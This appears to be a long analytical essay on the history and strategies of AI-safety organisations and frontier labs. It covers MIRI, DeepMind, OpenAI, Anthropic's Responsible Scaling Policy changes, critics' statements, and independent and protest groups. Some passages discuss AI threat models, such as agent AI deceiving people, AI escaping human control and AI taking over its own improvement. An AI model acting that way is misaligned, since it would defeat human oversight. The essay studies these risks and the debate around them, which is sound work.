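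In May 2012 Karnofsky published his critique on LessWrong, arguing that SIAI's plan was dangerous even if it succeeded on its own terms. He put the chance of disaster above 90% if someone switched on an AGI, even after 100 of the world's most capable people had checked the proof that it was Friendly. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers with decades of practice still publish security proofs that contain errors or prove the wrong thing. Goertzel had raised much the same doubt, and neither SIAI nor anyone else had a good answer to it.

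Karnofsky's best-known objection was that SIAI had overlooked "tool AI". Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and shows the best one, and the driver decides whether to take it. In Karnofsky's description, a tool and an agent both calculate which action A would maximize some quantity P, given a fixed set of data D. An agent is then instructed to carry out A, while a tool is instructed to display A to its user, along with the likely consequences and the alternatives. Because a tool has no goal that it could advance by deceiving anyone, he argued, people could safely use it to study AGI, and even to test utility functions before giving one to an agent.

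Yudkowsky had already argued in 2008 that a machine that only answers questions still needs goals to decide how to think, because it has to choose what information to gather and pick a few good answers out of a vast number of possible ones. Karnofsky found this vague, since ordinary software does such things without wanting anything. He was right about the software of 2012. But a tool that waits for a person's approval is slower than an agent that does not, and in a business such as stock trading the slower program loses money. AI companies first sold language models that answered questions, then followed that incentive and let the same models run commands and carry out long tasks by themselves.

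Karnofsky anticipated that people might build agents to get ahead of their rivals. He argued that anyone that reckless would also ignore SIAI's theory, so the right protection was security measures to stop them. This is a strong argument against relying on Friendliness theory. It also makes tool AI much less reassuring than it seemed, because Karnofsky accepted that somebody might build an agent anyway.

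He also thought it more than 90% likely that the distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would prove irrelevant. Programmers usually judge how intelligent a program is by whether it does what people want, so they might build in friendliness along the way. He compared some of SIAI's work to designing Facebook before the Internet was in use.

The rest of Karnofsky's critique was about SIAI as an organization. He complained of the theft, its few publications and its lack of impressive endorsements. He also saw no compelling evidence for the belief among staff and supporters in their own superior rationality. He concluded that donors would probably help SIAI's mission more by withholding money. Some supporters had told him that even a tiny chance of saving the world justified a donation. He rejected that reasoning and pointed out that Vassar and Yudkowsky rejected it too.

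SIAI took the criticism well. Muehlhauser read a draft of Karnofsky's post and generally agreed that each complaint was either correct or one SIAI had failed to answer clearly in writing. In a comment under the post, he added that the institute was already going through comprehensive changes. Yudkowsky called the post the second attempt at informed criticism of SIAI, after Hanson's.

In April 2013 the renamed institute announced that it would do less outreach and concentrate on the mathematics of Friendly AI. Karnofsky met its leaders again that October, this time with Amodei and the researcher Jacob Steinhardt. According to Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky's next task was to write up the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, perhaps posting the first draft on Facebook.

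### Idealized agents or current machine learning

MIRI's mathematicians studied idealized agents, precisely defined reasoners that nobody could build, to find out where existing theories of rational behaviour fail. In the standard theory, an agent stands outside its environment and exchanges information with it through a fixed channel. A real AI is part of the world it reasons about, has limited time, and may be able to change its own code. *Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues, dealt with a reasoner that has to estimate how likely a mathematical statement is before it can prove or disprove it. The paper treats these estimates as prices in a betting market, and counts them as good if no trader with a practical strategy can make unlimited profits from them while risking only a limited loss.

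The argument for this work is that nobody can check whether a machine reasons reliably without first defining reliable reasoning. However, the first AGI might be a trained neural network in which nothing corresponds to the theory. Researchers who study today's networks can at least run experiments, but their results may stop holding once systems become much smarter, the situation MIRI most wanted to prepare for.

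Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker that grew out of GiveWell's research into new causes, reviewed MIRI's technical work in 2016. That August it gave MIRI $500,000 "despite our strong reservations about the technical research we reviewed", according to the grant write-up quoted in Timelines. Muehlhauser had left MIRI for a job at Open Philanthropy the year before, but the write-up does not read as favouritism. In July 2017 Daniel Dewey, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI risk, published the best case he could make for MIRI's approach and explained why he found other approaches more promising, such as having AI systems learn from people how to reason.

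Three months later Open Philanthropy granted MIRI $3.75 million over three years. One reason was a very positive review of *Logical Induction* by a machine learning researcher whom it considered outstanding. Another was that it now funded more groups in the field, so a grant to MIRI would look less like an endorsement of MIRI's approach. The review is good evidence that MIRI could do serious mathematics, but weaker evidence that the mathematics would make AI safe, which had been Dewey's question. Open Philanthropy made further grants, including one in 2018 for an AI safety retraining programme and larger ones of about $2.1 million in 2019 and $7.7 million in 2020. By July 2022 the total had passed $14.7 million, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*.

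MIRI had also tried to work on current methods. In July 2016 it announced a second research agenda, on aligning advanced machine learning systems. A year later it largely shelved the agenda because Patrick LaVictoire and Jessica Taylor had left and Andrew Critch had taken leave.

From 2017 MIRI put its main effort into a more ambitious project, to find a new foundation for AI that would be easier to align because it did not depend on gradient descent, the method of training neural networks by many small corrections. MIRI kept most of this research secret. Nate Soares, who had succeeded Muehlhauser as executive director in 2015, reported in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the project had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. Soares didn't know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem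 or the theory itself, but he thought the work was going too slowly given how soon AGI might arrive. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project.

This admission is credible because it could only make fundraising harder. But outsiders couldn't examine the failed work, so they learned little about whether someone else should try again. MIRI was also still working on idealized agents. The same 2020 report describes Garrabrant's new mathematical account of the boundary between an agent and its world, and Vanessa Kosoy's theory of how to reason when the truth may not be among the possibilities considered.

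MIRI tried again to work with current machine learning in late 2021, when it offered more than $1 million for stories annotated with a character's thoughts, to train language models to show their reasoning. It closed the project in May 2024 because the data had arrived too slowly to keep up with the field. The following month Garrabrant and the rest of the team studying idealized agents left to continue their research agenda independently, MIRI having moved on to other work. One employee, giving a personal opinion in a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, called that team's work "a slam dunk at the time" but said that a large research push around 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

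### The turn to public advocacy

By late 2021 Yudkowsky saw no way out "through hard work alone", and MIRI's leaders had little hope left for any alignment research, including their own. They had also long assumed that governments would not listen, but the public reaction to ChatGPT changed their minds. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in *TIME* for an indefinite, worldwide ban on large new training runs. Bourgon says the article was the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Majority Leader Chuck Schumer opened a US Senate forum by asking the guests how likely they thought an AI doomsday was.

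Bourgon replaced Soares as head of MIRI that October, though Soares stayed on the board, according to *Announcing MIRI's new CEO and leadership team* (2023). The new strategy put policy and communications ahead of research. MIRI wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, or at least to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop dangerous projects later. Bourgon admitted this strategy was very unlikely to save anyone, but thought every other plan he knew of was even less likely to work.

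This was still the rule Yudkowsky had adopted in 2002. At first it applied only to SIAI, which hoped to finish the theory and then build the machine. Once MIRI stopped expecting anyone to finish the theory in time, the rule meant that nobody should build the machine. An enforced ban also answered Legg's objection directly, because it would hold back the careless group too. But governments would have to enforce it, and MIRI had far less experience working with governments than doing mathematics.

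One staff member dissented in a note to Bourgon's update, arguing that over the medium to long term MIRI was better at research than at public relations, and could do more good by helping regulators write safety standards and persuading the people who run AI companies. MIRI partly followed this advice in 2024 by setting up a Technical Governance Team, which began by answering official consultations on AI policy in the United States and at the United Nations.

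Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect present-day people to solve alignment, even with a pause. They would use the time to enhance human intelligence, for example by copying human minds into computers, and leave alignment to the enhanced people. The technology for this does not exist, so the pause would have to last long enough to develop it. Yudkowsky had also wanted research on enhancing human intelligence in 2002, but he thought it would need at least $100 million a year, which nobody was offering.

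In December 2024 MIRI (2024) said an extinction-level catastrophe was "extremely likely" unless governments suspended frontier AI research. Yudkowsky and Soares made the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. MIRI has given away 1,000 electronic copies of the book, "in celebration of still being alive and fighting". MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) introduced AI StopWatch, a news channel on AI, and six papers by the governance team for a workshop at a machine learning conference. In October MIRI updated a memo collecting evidence that China is willing to negotiate over AI.

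## Build it before less careful rivals do: DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence

MIRI's leaders concluded that nobody should build AGI until somebody knew how to make it safe. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Safe Superintelligence shared much of their fear and decided to build it themselves. All four companies started from versions of one argument:

1. Someone will build AGI whether or not we do.
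2. It matters a great deal who builds it first.
3. We would be more careful than whoever is now in the lead.
4. Therefore we should build it.

Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, stated the first two premises in an email to Elon Musk on 25 May 2015, which a LessWrong user reprinted in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*. Altman thought it was "almost definitely not" possible to stop humanity from developing AI, and wrote that it would therefore be good for "someone other than Google to do it first".

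The conclusion also depends on a new company removing at least as much danger by being careful as it adds by speeding up the race. The founders seldom stated this premise, and most of the dispute over Anthropic is about it.

### DeepMind

In 2008, Shane Legg warned Yudkowsky that a group that waited for a theory of friendly AI would lose the race to build AGI. After his doctorate, Legg joined a neuroscience unit at University College London, where he met Demis Hassabis, a former chess prodigy and video game designer. They founded DeepMind in London in 2010 with Mustafa Suleyman, a friend of Hassabis's family.

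Few investors at the time would fund AGI research with no product in sight, but Peter Thiel, an early SIAI donor, was an exception. The journalist Cade Metz reports that Yudkowsky introduced Legg and Hassabis to Thiel in August 2010, around the time of the Singularity Summit, where both men spoke. As Hassabis tells it, he talked to Thiel about chess at a party and saved the pitch for later. Thiel's fund then invested, reportedly about £1.4 million. The details rest on people's memories of a party, but Thiel's ties to SIAI make the connection believable. If the story is right, SIAI helped DeepMind get funding even though DeepMind would not wait for the theory that SIAI wanted finished first.

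DeepMind's founders thought that people who took the danger seriously should build AGI first. When they started the company in 2010, the race had no leader they could claim to be more careful than. Legg said in 2011 that AI was the risk he worried about most this century, and Hassabis has said he always imagined slowing down near the end so that the best scientists could work on safety. Slowing down would require a comfortable lead, which became harder to keep with each later company founded on the same argument.

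Google bought DeepMind in January 2014, and the two later fell out over who would control its AGI.

### OpenAI

DeepMind's sale to Google made Altman and Musk worry about Google's lead in AI. In June 2015 Altman proposed a lab of seven to ten people, whose technology would belong to a foundation. The lab would create the first general AI and use it for "individual empowerment", a distributed version of the future that he thought was the safest. Safety would be "a first-class requirement". A board of five would decide what was good for the world when that was unclear. Altman suggested himself, Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as its members, and Musk agreed to the whole proposal.

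OpenAI's founders therefore feared concentrated power at least as much as careless engineering. Greg Brockman told a *Wired* fact-checker in 2016 that many AI agents of similar ability could keep any single bad actor in check. That idea is hard to reconcile with five people deciding for everyone. It also weakens the reason for being first, because the first developer would not keep its lead if many agents ended up with similar ability.

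Musk thought the planned announcement of $100 million would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending. He wanted to announce $1 billion and promised to cover whatever other donors did not. OpenAI said years later that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

On 11 December 2015, the day OpenAI launched, Altman told Musk he had heard that DeepMind would make the whole team "massive counteroffers" the next day. OpenAI had offered its founding staff $175,000 a year each. The day after the launch, it added $100,000 to each salary and asked them to promise personally to ignore counteroffers. In February, Brockman was still asking how much to offer, since one candidate earned $800,000 a year at Facebook. Musk told him to offer more, because otherwise "we will get whipped by Deepmind".

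That month Musk guessed that DeepMind's chance of creating a "deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Sutskever, by then OpenAI's research director, answered that the field still lacked key ideas, and he was right. Musk's rule is sensible for a company that wants to win, but if every company follows it, each speeds up to match progress that the others have not made.

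### Anthropic

Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI around the end of 2020, after a quarrel with its leadership, and founded Anthropic in early 2021. In May they announced that they had raised $124 million from investors led by Jaan Tallinn, who had also backed SIAI and DeepMind.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes the theory behind Anthropic. He thinks the risk from AI depends on how developers train a model, what safeguards they add and whether they hold it back when something looks wrong. A company that made these choices well could lower the risk from everyone's models by publishing safety techniques for others to copy and by attracting talented people whom rivals would want to win back. He calls this the Race to the Top. When candidates join because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down.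 He says a few such conversations almost always make those companies much more interested in the practice.

Amodei denies that this means "rushing to build safe AI faster than others can build unsafe AI". In his version, a company tries to influence the other builders, and it can do some of that without leading. He adds that a leading company has more influence, but admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field". He still applies the second premise to governments, because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

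### Safe Superintelligence and xAI

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024, six months after he and other board members dismissed Altman. In June he founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy, and by September they had raised $1 billion from investors including Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia. They thought the danger came from commercial pressure to rush products out, so they planned to sell nothing until they had built a safe superintelligence.

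This protects researchers from sales targets, but it leaves outsiders with little to inspect, and people would have no experience with weaker systems before the finished one was released. Sutskever said in November 2025 that he had come to see more value in gradual release.

In March 2023, Musk signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause. He announced xAI that July, reasoning that others would build AGI anyway.

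### Were the newcomers more careful?

OpenAI was founded as a safer alternative to Google, but its record of being more careful is mixed at best. It was the less cautious of the two in releasing chatbots. By 2022 Google had built chatbots but kept them from general release, partly because they made things up. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and Google then rushed to catch up.

Anthropic has a better claim to being more careful than its rivals. Independent reviewers graded nine companies for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), and Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66 points). According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, Anthropic led in five of six areas, and OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment. The institute has no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, since the institute's chair and president both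 signed a statement against the company four months later. xAI scored 0.65, an F, and fell from fourth place to seventh. Safe Superintelligence was not among the nine companies graded.

One limit of the grades is that some areas, such as information sharing, reward a company for publishing what it does. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the index penalizes companies that release their models for others to modify (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026). The reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all banned military uses of their models and then gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026.

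Conduct that costs money is better evidence than published policy. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei told critics in October 2026 that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model for four months and refused to sell to companies under Chinese control. But Jacob Coxon, who had worked at both Anthropic and OpenAI, said the two companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety (Fortune, 2026).

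Anthropic is probably more careful than OpenAI, and clearly more careful than xAI. But the third premise is only a comparison, so it can be true of Anthropic even if Anthropic is too careless to build AGI safely.

### Does another company make the race worse?

A little arithmetic shows what the two sides disagree about. Suppose that, with no newcomer, the leader builds AGI and has a chance r of causing a catastrophe. A more careful newcomer would have a lower chance, c, and it gets there first with probability q. The extra competition makes everybody hurry, which adds h to the risk whoever wins. The total risk is then q × c + (1 − q) × r + h, and the newcomer has made the world safer only if

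q × (r − c) > h.

If r is 20%, c is 10% and the newcomer has a one in four chance of being first, its care lowers the risk by 2.5 percentage points. If the extra hurry raises the risk by more than that, the world would have been safer without the newcomer. These numbers are invented, and nobody has good estimates of the real ones.

Amodei's Race to the Top adds another benefit. If the newcomer's example lowers its rivals' risk by m, the condition becomes

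q × (r − c) + (1 − q) × m > h.

If m is three percentage points, the benefit rises from 2.5 to 4.75 points. Anthropic's defenders believe m is large, while its critics believe h is larger.

Critics begin with work that Anthropic's founders did before the company existed. Several of them helped to build GPT-3 at OpenAI, and in January 2020 some of them published research showing that language models improve predictably with more data, more computing power and greater size. Other companies could take that as a reason to spend more. The criticism of the founders' judgement is fair, but it does not show that leaving OpenAI made things worse.

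In the summer of 2022, Anthropic had a working version of its chatbot, Claude, and chose not to release it for fear of setting off a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months later, so Anthropic's restraint delayed the race very little. The journalists Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in 2023 that OpenAI's leaders had hurried partly because they heard that Anthropic was developing a chatbot. If so, Anthropic's founding sped up the race before the company had released anything. The effect may have been a matter of months, since OpenAI already had the technology and a strong reason to sell it.

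Shaya Zarkesh (2026), in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, describes a slower effect. Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, came to lead a research infrastructure team and quit in the summer of 2026, partly from doubt that the company's existence made the world better off. Zarkesh thinks the staff are sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world. But people who believe their company is the most likely to do good have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and compromises on safety become easier to justify. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do research on making models more capable at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

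Belief in the third premise can therefore make it less true. A company that doubted its own virtue would find it easier to accept second place. Zarkesh is one former employee, who saw Anthropic only from late 2024, but the company's public conduct fits the account. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), recounts the charges that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin made against the company in October 2026, including a comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Amodei wrote soon afterwards that the Race to the Top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading, and he conceded to Calvin that Anthropic could have handled the matter better.

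### The pause that Anthropic gave up

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of if-then commitments. For example, if a model became capable enough to help people make biological weapons, Anthropic would add stricter safeguards against misuse and theft. The company also promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI. For people who worried about an AI race, this promise was the most reassuring thing about Anthropic, because it limited how far the company would race.

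Anthropic dropped the unconditional promise on 24 February 2026. The third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures unilaterally. It argues that if one company paused while others went ahead, the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor reported that one executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

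Anthropic (2026) gave more reasons in an accompanying post. Its staff had found it surprisingly hard to tell whether a model had crossed a threshold. Models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, but that did not prove they were dangerous. Laboratory trials took so long that more powerful models were out before the trials finished. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to provide some safeguards needed later, such as protection against the most capable foreign intelligence services.

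The new policy still contains two promises to delay:

- If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor at the frontier can make such an argument, it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good.

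Neither promise applies when Anthropic is level with its rivals and at least one of them is careless. This is the usual situation in a race, and the one in which Anthropic would give up the most by pausing. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous CA23 (2026) doubts that Anthropic will have even a month's lead to use for safety work. If that is right, the first promise will produce very little delay.

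Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its commitments, and that some no longer believe any AI company's promises. Anthropic had always called the policy a living document, and it openly announced that it was dropping its promise to pause. But people make such promises because they expect to be tempted to break them later. Anthropic gave up the promise before it had ever led to a pause, and conceded that the situation it feared, in which pausing alone would leave the world less safe, "has not yet arisen".

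### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a coalition of scientists, lawyers, campaigners and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They accuse the company of racing to build self-improving AI first while warning that it could escape human control, of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public, and of weakening its safety pledges. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The share sale raised more than $81 billion and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026).

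The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organized the statement. In its announcement that day, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), the center said it had "joined" the coalition. Six days later, it said in its newsletter that it had led the coalition. By then more than 1,000 people had signed. Constantin (2026), in *'Not a safe AI company'*, lists the Nobel economist Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics among the signatories. Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to build AI as fast as possible, signed alongside people who want to stop AI development, including Nate Soares of MIRI and the founder of PauseAI.

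The breadth of the list is less impressive than it looks. A Fields Medal doesn't qualify anyone to judge a company's safety practices. The signatories could agree on the complaint that Anthropic "lobbied for self-serving regulation" because Verdon can take it to mean too much regulation and Soares too little. Some also have ties to competitors. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI, and Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, became a safety adviser to xAI when it launched.

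The signatories also say that Anthropic weakened its pledges "quietly", which is unfair because the company published its reasons at length. More importantly, they never claim that anyone else is safer. They acknowledge that Anthropic's rivals are racing too, and single it out because only Anthropic markets itself as the safety company. That is a reasonable objection to its marketing, but it doesn't refute the founding argument, because the founders only claimed to be better than the alternative.

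Soares, writing as So8res (2026), says in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that he does not know whether it can be moral to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that you can do it more safely than your competitors. But he argues that anyone who takes on that job has an even greater duty to do everything possible to "change the circumstances". On this view, even someone who accepts all three premises should try hard to make the first one false.

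### Anthropic's reply

Amodei answered most of these charges in his October exchange with Calvin. Calvin had listed nine, including deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending to speed up AI research with AI, the February policy change, and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state AI law. Amodei called the spending ordinary business and defended the policy change by saying Anthropic needed the flexibility. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled the bill better.

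He then listed his own examples of choices that had been good for safety and bad for business. Anthropic supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular. The company blocks many biological questions to stop people making weapons. It also clashed with the US Department of War and backed limits on chip exports. Mowshowitz, who has often criticized Anthropic, agrees that these choices were costly, though he suspects that other considerations forced the company to make several of them.

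Amodei also has an answer to Soares. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and he has since outlined a law with speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Musk both responded favourably. Eleven years after Altman's email to Musk, both were open to the idea that people could at least control how fast AGI arrives. Karpf grants that Amodei may be sincere but objects to letting the company that is winning the race decide the pace. Amodei still thinks a full stop is neither possible nor desirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but he names no finding that would persuade it.

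Anthropic also argues in its defence that a company without frontier models cannot study them. This argument has some force for now, since the most important dangers may appear only in the strongest systems. However, Anthropic has begun to give outside evaluators access like an employee's. If a law required every company to do the same, researchers could study the strongest models without founding a company to build them, but no such law exists.

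### Evidence that would decide between them

To estimate m, somebody would have to show that rivals adopted safer practices because of Anthropic. The company points out that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar policies within months of its own. But the British government was asking AI companies for such policies before its summit in November 2023, so the timing is weak evidence of Anthropic's influence. CA23, though a critic, thinks Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' practices. A better test would use practices that Anthropic started, that no government had requested, and that rivals copied after losing recruits. Amodei says this happens regularly, but he refers only to "practice X" and gives no specific cases or dates that outsiders could check.

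If other companies cite Anthropic's February decision when they drop their own promises, its example will have raised the risk they pose rather than lowered it, and m could become negative.

Internal records about release dates would help to measure h. Musk's lawsuit made public messages that show what OpenAI's founders thought about DeepMind in 2015 and 2016. Similar messages from later years could show whether OpenAI and Google brought forward launches or cut short safety tests in response to Anthropic. If OpenAI and Google mostly reacted to each other, adding Anthropic did little harm.

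The remaining evidence is Anthropic's behaviour. It held back Mythos for four months, which counts in its favour and would count for more if the company showed what it fixed in that time. A harder test will come if Anthropic has a model it cannot show to be safe and a careless rival has already caught up, a situation in which the February policy does not require it to wait.

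## Work outside the companies, or campaign to stop them

Many people who left OpenAI, or who lost faith in the frontier labs without ever joining one, chose not to start another lab. Some think safety work has to be independent, because nobody should rely on a company to evaluate its own products. Others think the companies must be stopped, and that measuring the danger achieves little unless somebody acts on the results. A person can hold both views, but the first leads to testing models and writing forecasts, while the second leads to lobbying politicians and protesting outside company offices.

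### Christiano, ARC and METR

Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI, left at the end of January 2021, within weeks of Dario Amodei's group. In April he announced the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit with one staff member.

Christiano said in *AMA*, an online question session that spring, that he had left OpenAI mainly to do more theoretical work, for which it was not the best place. His departure was mostly not a protest, though the timing makes it look like one. He said it was "definitely not a complete coincidence" that he left when others did, since many of the colleagues he talked to had gone and he had less reason to stay. But he still recommended OpenAI to people who wanted to work on aligning the best current models. He thought alignment might fail simply because companies did a poor job at the critical moment, and that strong teams inside them were the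 best protection.

ARC hoped to find an algorithm for aligning powerful AI systems that looked, on paper, as if it should work. Christiano put the chance that this was possible at about 50%, and thought most people around him considered it much less likely. Such research is cheap; according to EA Forum's *Alignment Research Center*, ARC had received a little over $260,000 from Open Philanthropy by July 2022, a tiny fraction of MIRI's total.

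Testing frontier models costs far more than theoretical research, and evaluators need the companies' cooperation. In 2022 ARC hired Beth Barnes and started a team to explore independent testing, while Christiano kept to theory, according to METR's announcement as quoted in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. The team said in September 2023 that it would separate from ARC, and it took the name METR that December. The two groups needed different staff and different amounts of money. Christiano advised METR and sat on its board, though METR's *Paul Christiano* lists him as no longer affiliated.

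METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies, but it uses large amounts of free access to their models. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and would take gifts from individual employees of AI companies, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now refuses any donation made or directed by an employee of a frontier AI company.

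In September 2026 Christiano returned to OpenAI in an oversight role. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both the company and its nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The Foundation, however, says he is only a non-voting observer at the company. He also sits on the Foundation's safety and security committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

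### Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo says in his LessWrong profile, *Daniel Kokotajlo*, that he quit OpenAI after "losing confidence that it would behave responsibly around the time of AGI". He resigned in April 2024, according to Gizmodo's *Daniel Kokotajlo*.

He had become known in 2021 for "What 2026 Looks Like", a year-by-year forecast of AI progress that held up well. OpenAI hired him about a year later. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the job limited what he could say in public, and the sequel he had promised did not appear while he worked there. After leaving, he founded the AI Futures Project to write it, together with Eli Lifland, a top-ranked forecaster, and others. They published it in 2025 as *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AGI arrives within a few years.

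*AI 2027* is the clearest case for working outside a company. Kokotajlo could write it without secret data or a large computer, but as an OpenAI employee he could hardly have predicted in public that the company was heading for disaster.

The project has since moved from forecasting to recommending policy. *AI 2040: Plan A*, its 2026 scenario, is addressed to American policymakers. Thomas Larsen, the scenario's lead author, once worked at MIRI. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* describes it as a policy pathway to delaying superintelligence. Kokotajlo's group therefore now shares many of the protesters' aims, but pursues them by writing for officials.

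### Oxford closes the Future of Humanity Institute

Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) did independent research at Oxford, where it tried to shield its researchers from "ordinary academic pressures". It began with a three-year term and lasted 19 years before the university closed it.

In its closing statement, quoted in 404 Media's *Institute that pioneered AI existential risk research shuts down*, FHI blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" in the Faculty of Philosophy, to which it belonged. The faculty froze FHI's fundraising and hiring from 2020. In late 2023 it decided not to renew the remaining staff's contracts, and the institute closed on 16 April 2024. Anders Sandberg, a senior research fellow, wrote in the final report of "a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy", according to Oxford Times' *Oxford University close Elon Musk funded humanity institute*.

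In a very short statement to Daily Nous, a philosophy news site, Oxford called the closure a "difficult decision", thanked the researchers for an important contribution and said that others at the university would probably continue to work on the subject. It gave no reason for the closure. *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, a LessWrong post, includes a passage that is fairer to the faculty than the closing statement was. It compares FHI to a fish that "grew too big for its hole" and had to enlarge it, which upset the neighbours. It adds that a growing organization has to adjust its relations with its surroundings as well as its own management.

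That is probably close to the truth, but nobody outside can be sure without knowing the faculty's reasons. A lack of interested donors is unlikely to explain it, because the faculty would not have needed to forbid fundraising that would fail anyway. FHI was independent of the AI companies, but it still depended on a faculty that could stop it from hiring.

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) began as part of FHI, and The Decoder's *Nick Bostrom sparked a global AI debate* lists it among the spin-offs that became independent. GovAI continued after FHI closed and was still operating in 2026, when it analysed Anthropic's decision to drop its promise to pause.

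### PauseAI and Stop AI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch entrepreneur, founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. He took the idea from an open letter calling for a pause, which the Future of Life Institute had published that March. The institute later became PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants a temporary halt to training the most powerful general AI systems. Like MIRI after its turn to advocacy, it is trying to persuade governments, but through local chapters and small demonstrations. It held its first demonstration outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels.

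PauseAI's protests are deliberately tame. Its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, told *The Atlantic* that protesters stand in one place and perhaps deliver a message, without blocking streets or keeping anyone from work. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter, who had met through PauseAI, thought this was not enough and started Stop AI in 2024. They took their methods from Gene Sharp's 1973 handbook of nonviolent action, which includes sit-ins and deliberately going to jail, according to the extracts in *Some key events described in the Atlantic article*. Stop AI also demands more than PauseAI does, calling for a permanent, worldwide ban on artificial superintelligence.

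The accounts agree that the two men and PauseAI parted over tactics, but differ on whether the men left or were expelled. "I kicked them out," Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI's separate American organization, told Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. PauseAI gave a milder explanation to Transformer for *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI*, saying that its leaders would not allow the two men to take illegal direct action, so they founded their own group. In UnHerd's *Inside the AI resistance* (2026), Reichstadter says the two bonded over civil resistance, which PauseAI does not permit. Elmore may well have expelled two men who were already leaving.

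Breaking the law brought Stop AI a lot of attention. Police arrested three of its protesters, including Reichstadter, for blocking the doors of OpenAI's offices in February 2025. That September, Reichstadter went on hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters. As the protesters' case headed for trial, their defence team served Altman with a subpoena while he was on stage in a San Francisco theatre. Stop AI also quarrelled with people who agreed with it about the danger. One of its protesters interrupted an effective altruism conference to insult the speaker and the audience, and the group criticized Yudkowsky online.

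ControlAI, an offshoot of the AI start-up Conjecture, lobbies politicians rather than holding demonstrations. It has persuaded members of both houses of the British parliament to sign a statement on the risk of extinction from AI. That result is modest, but more definite than any either protest group can show. There is no public evidence that any of the three groups has delayed a model.

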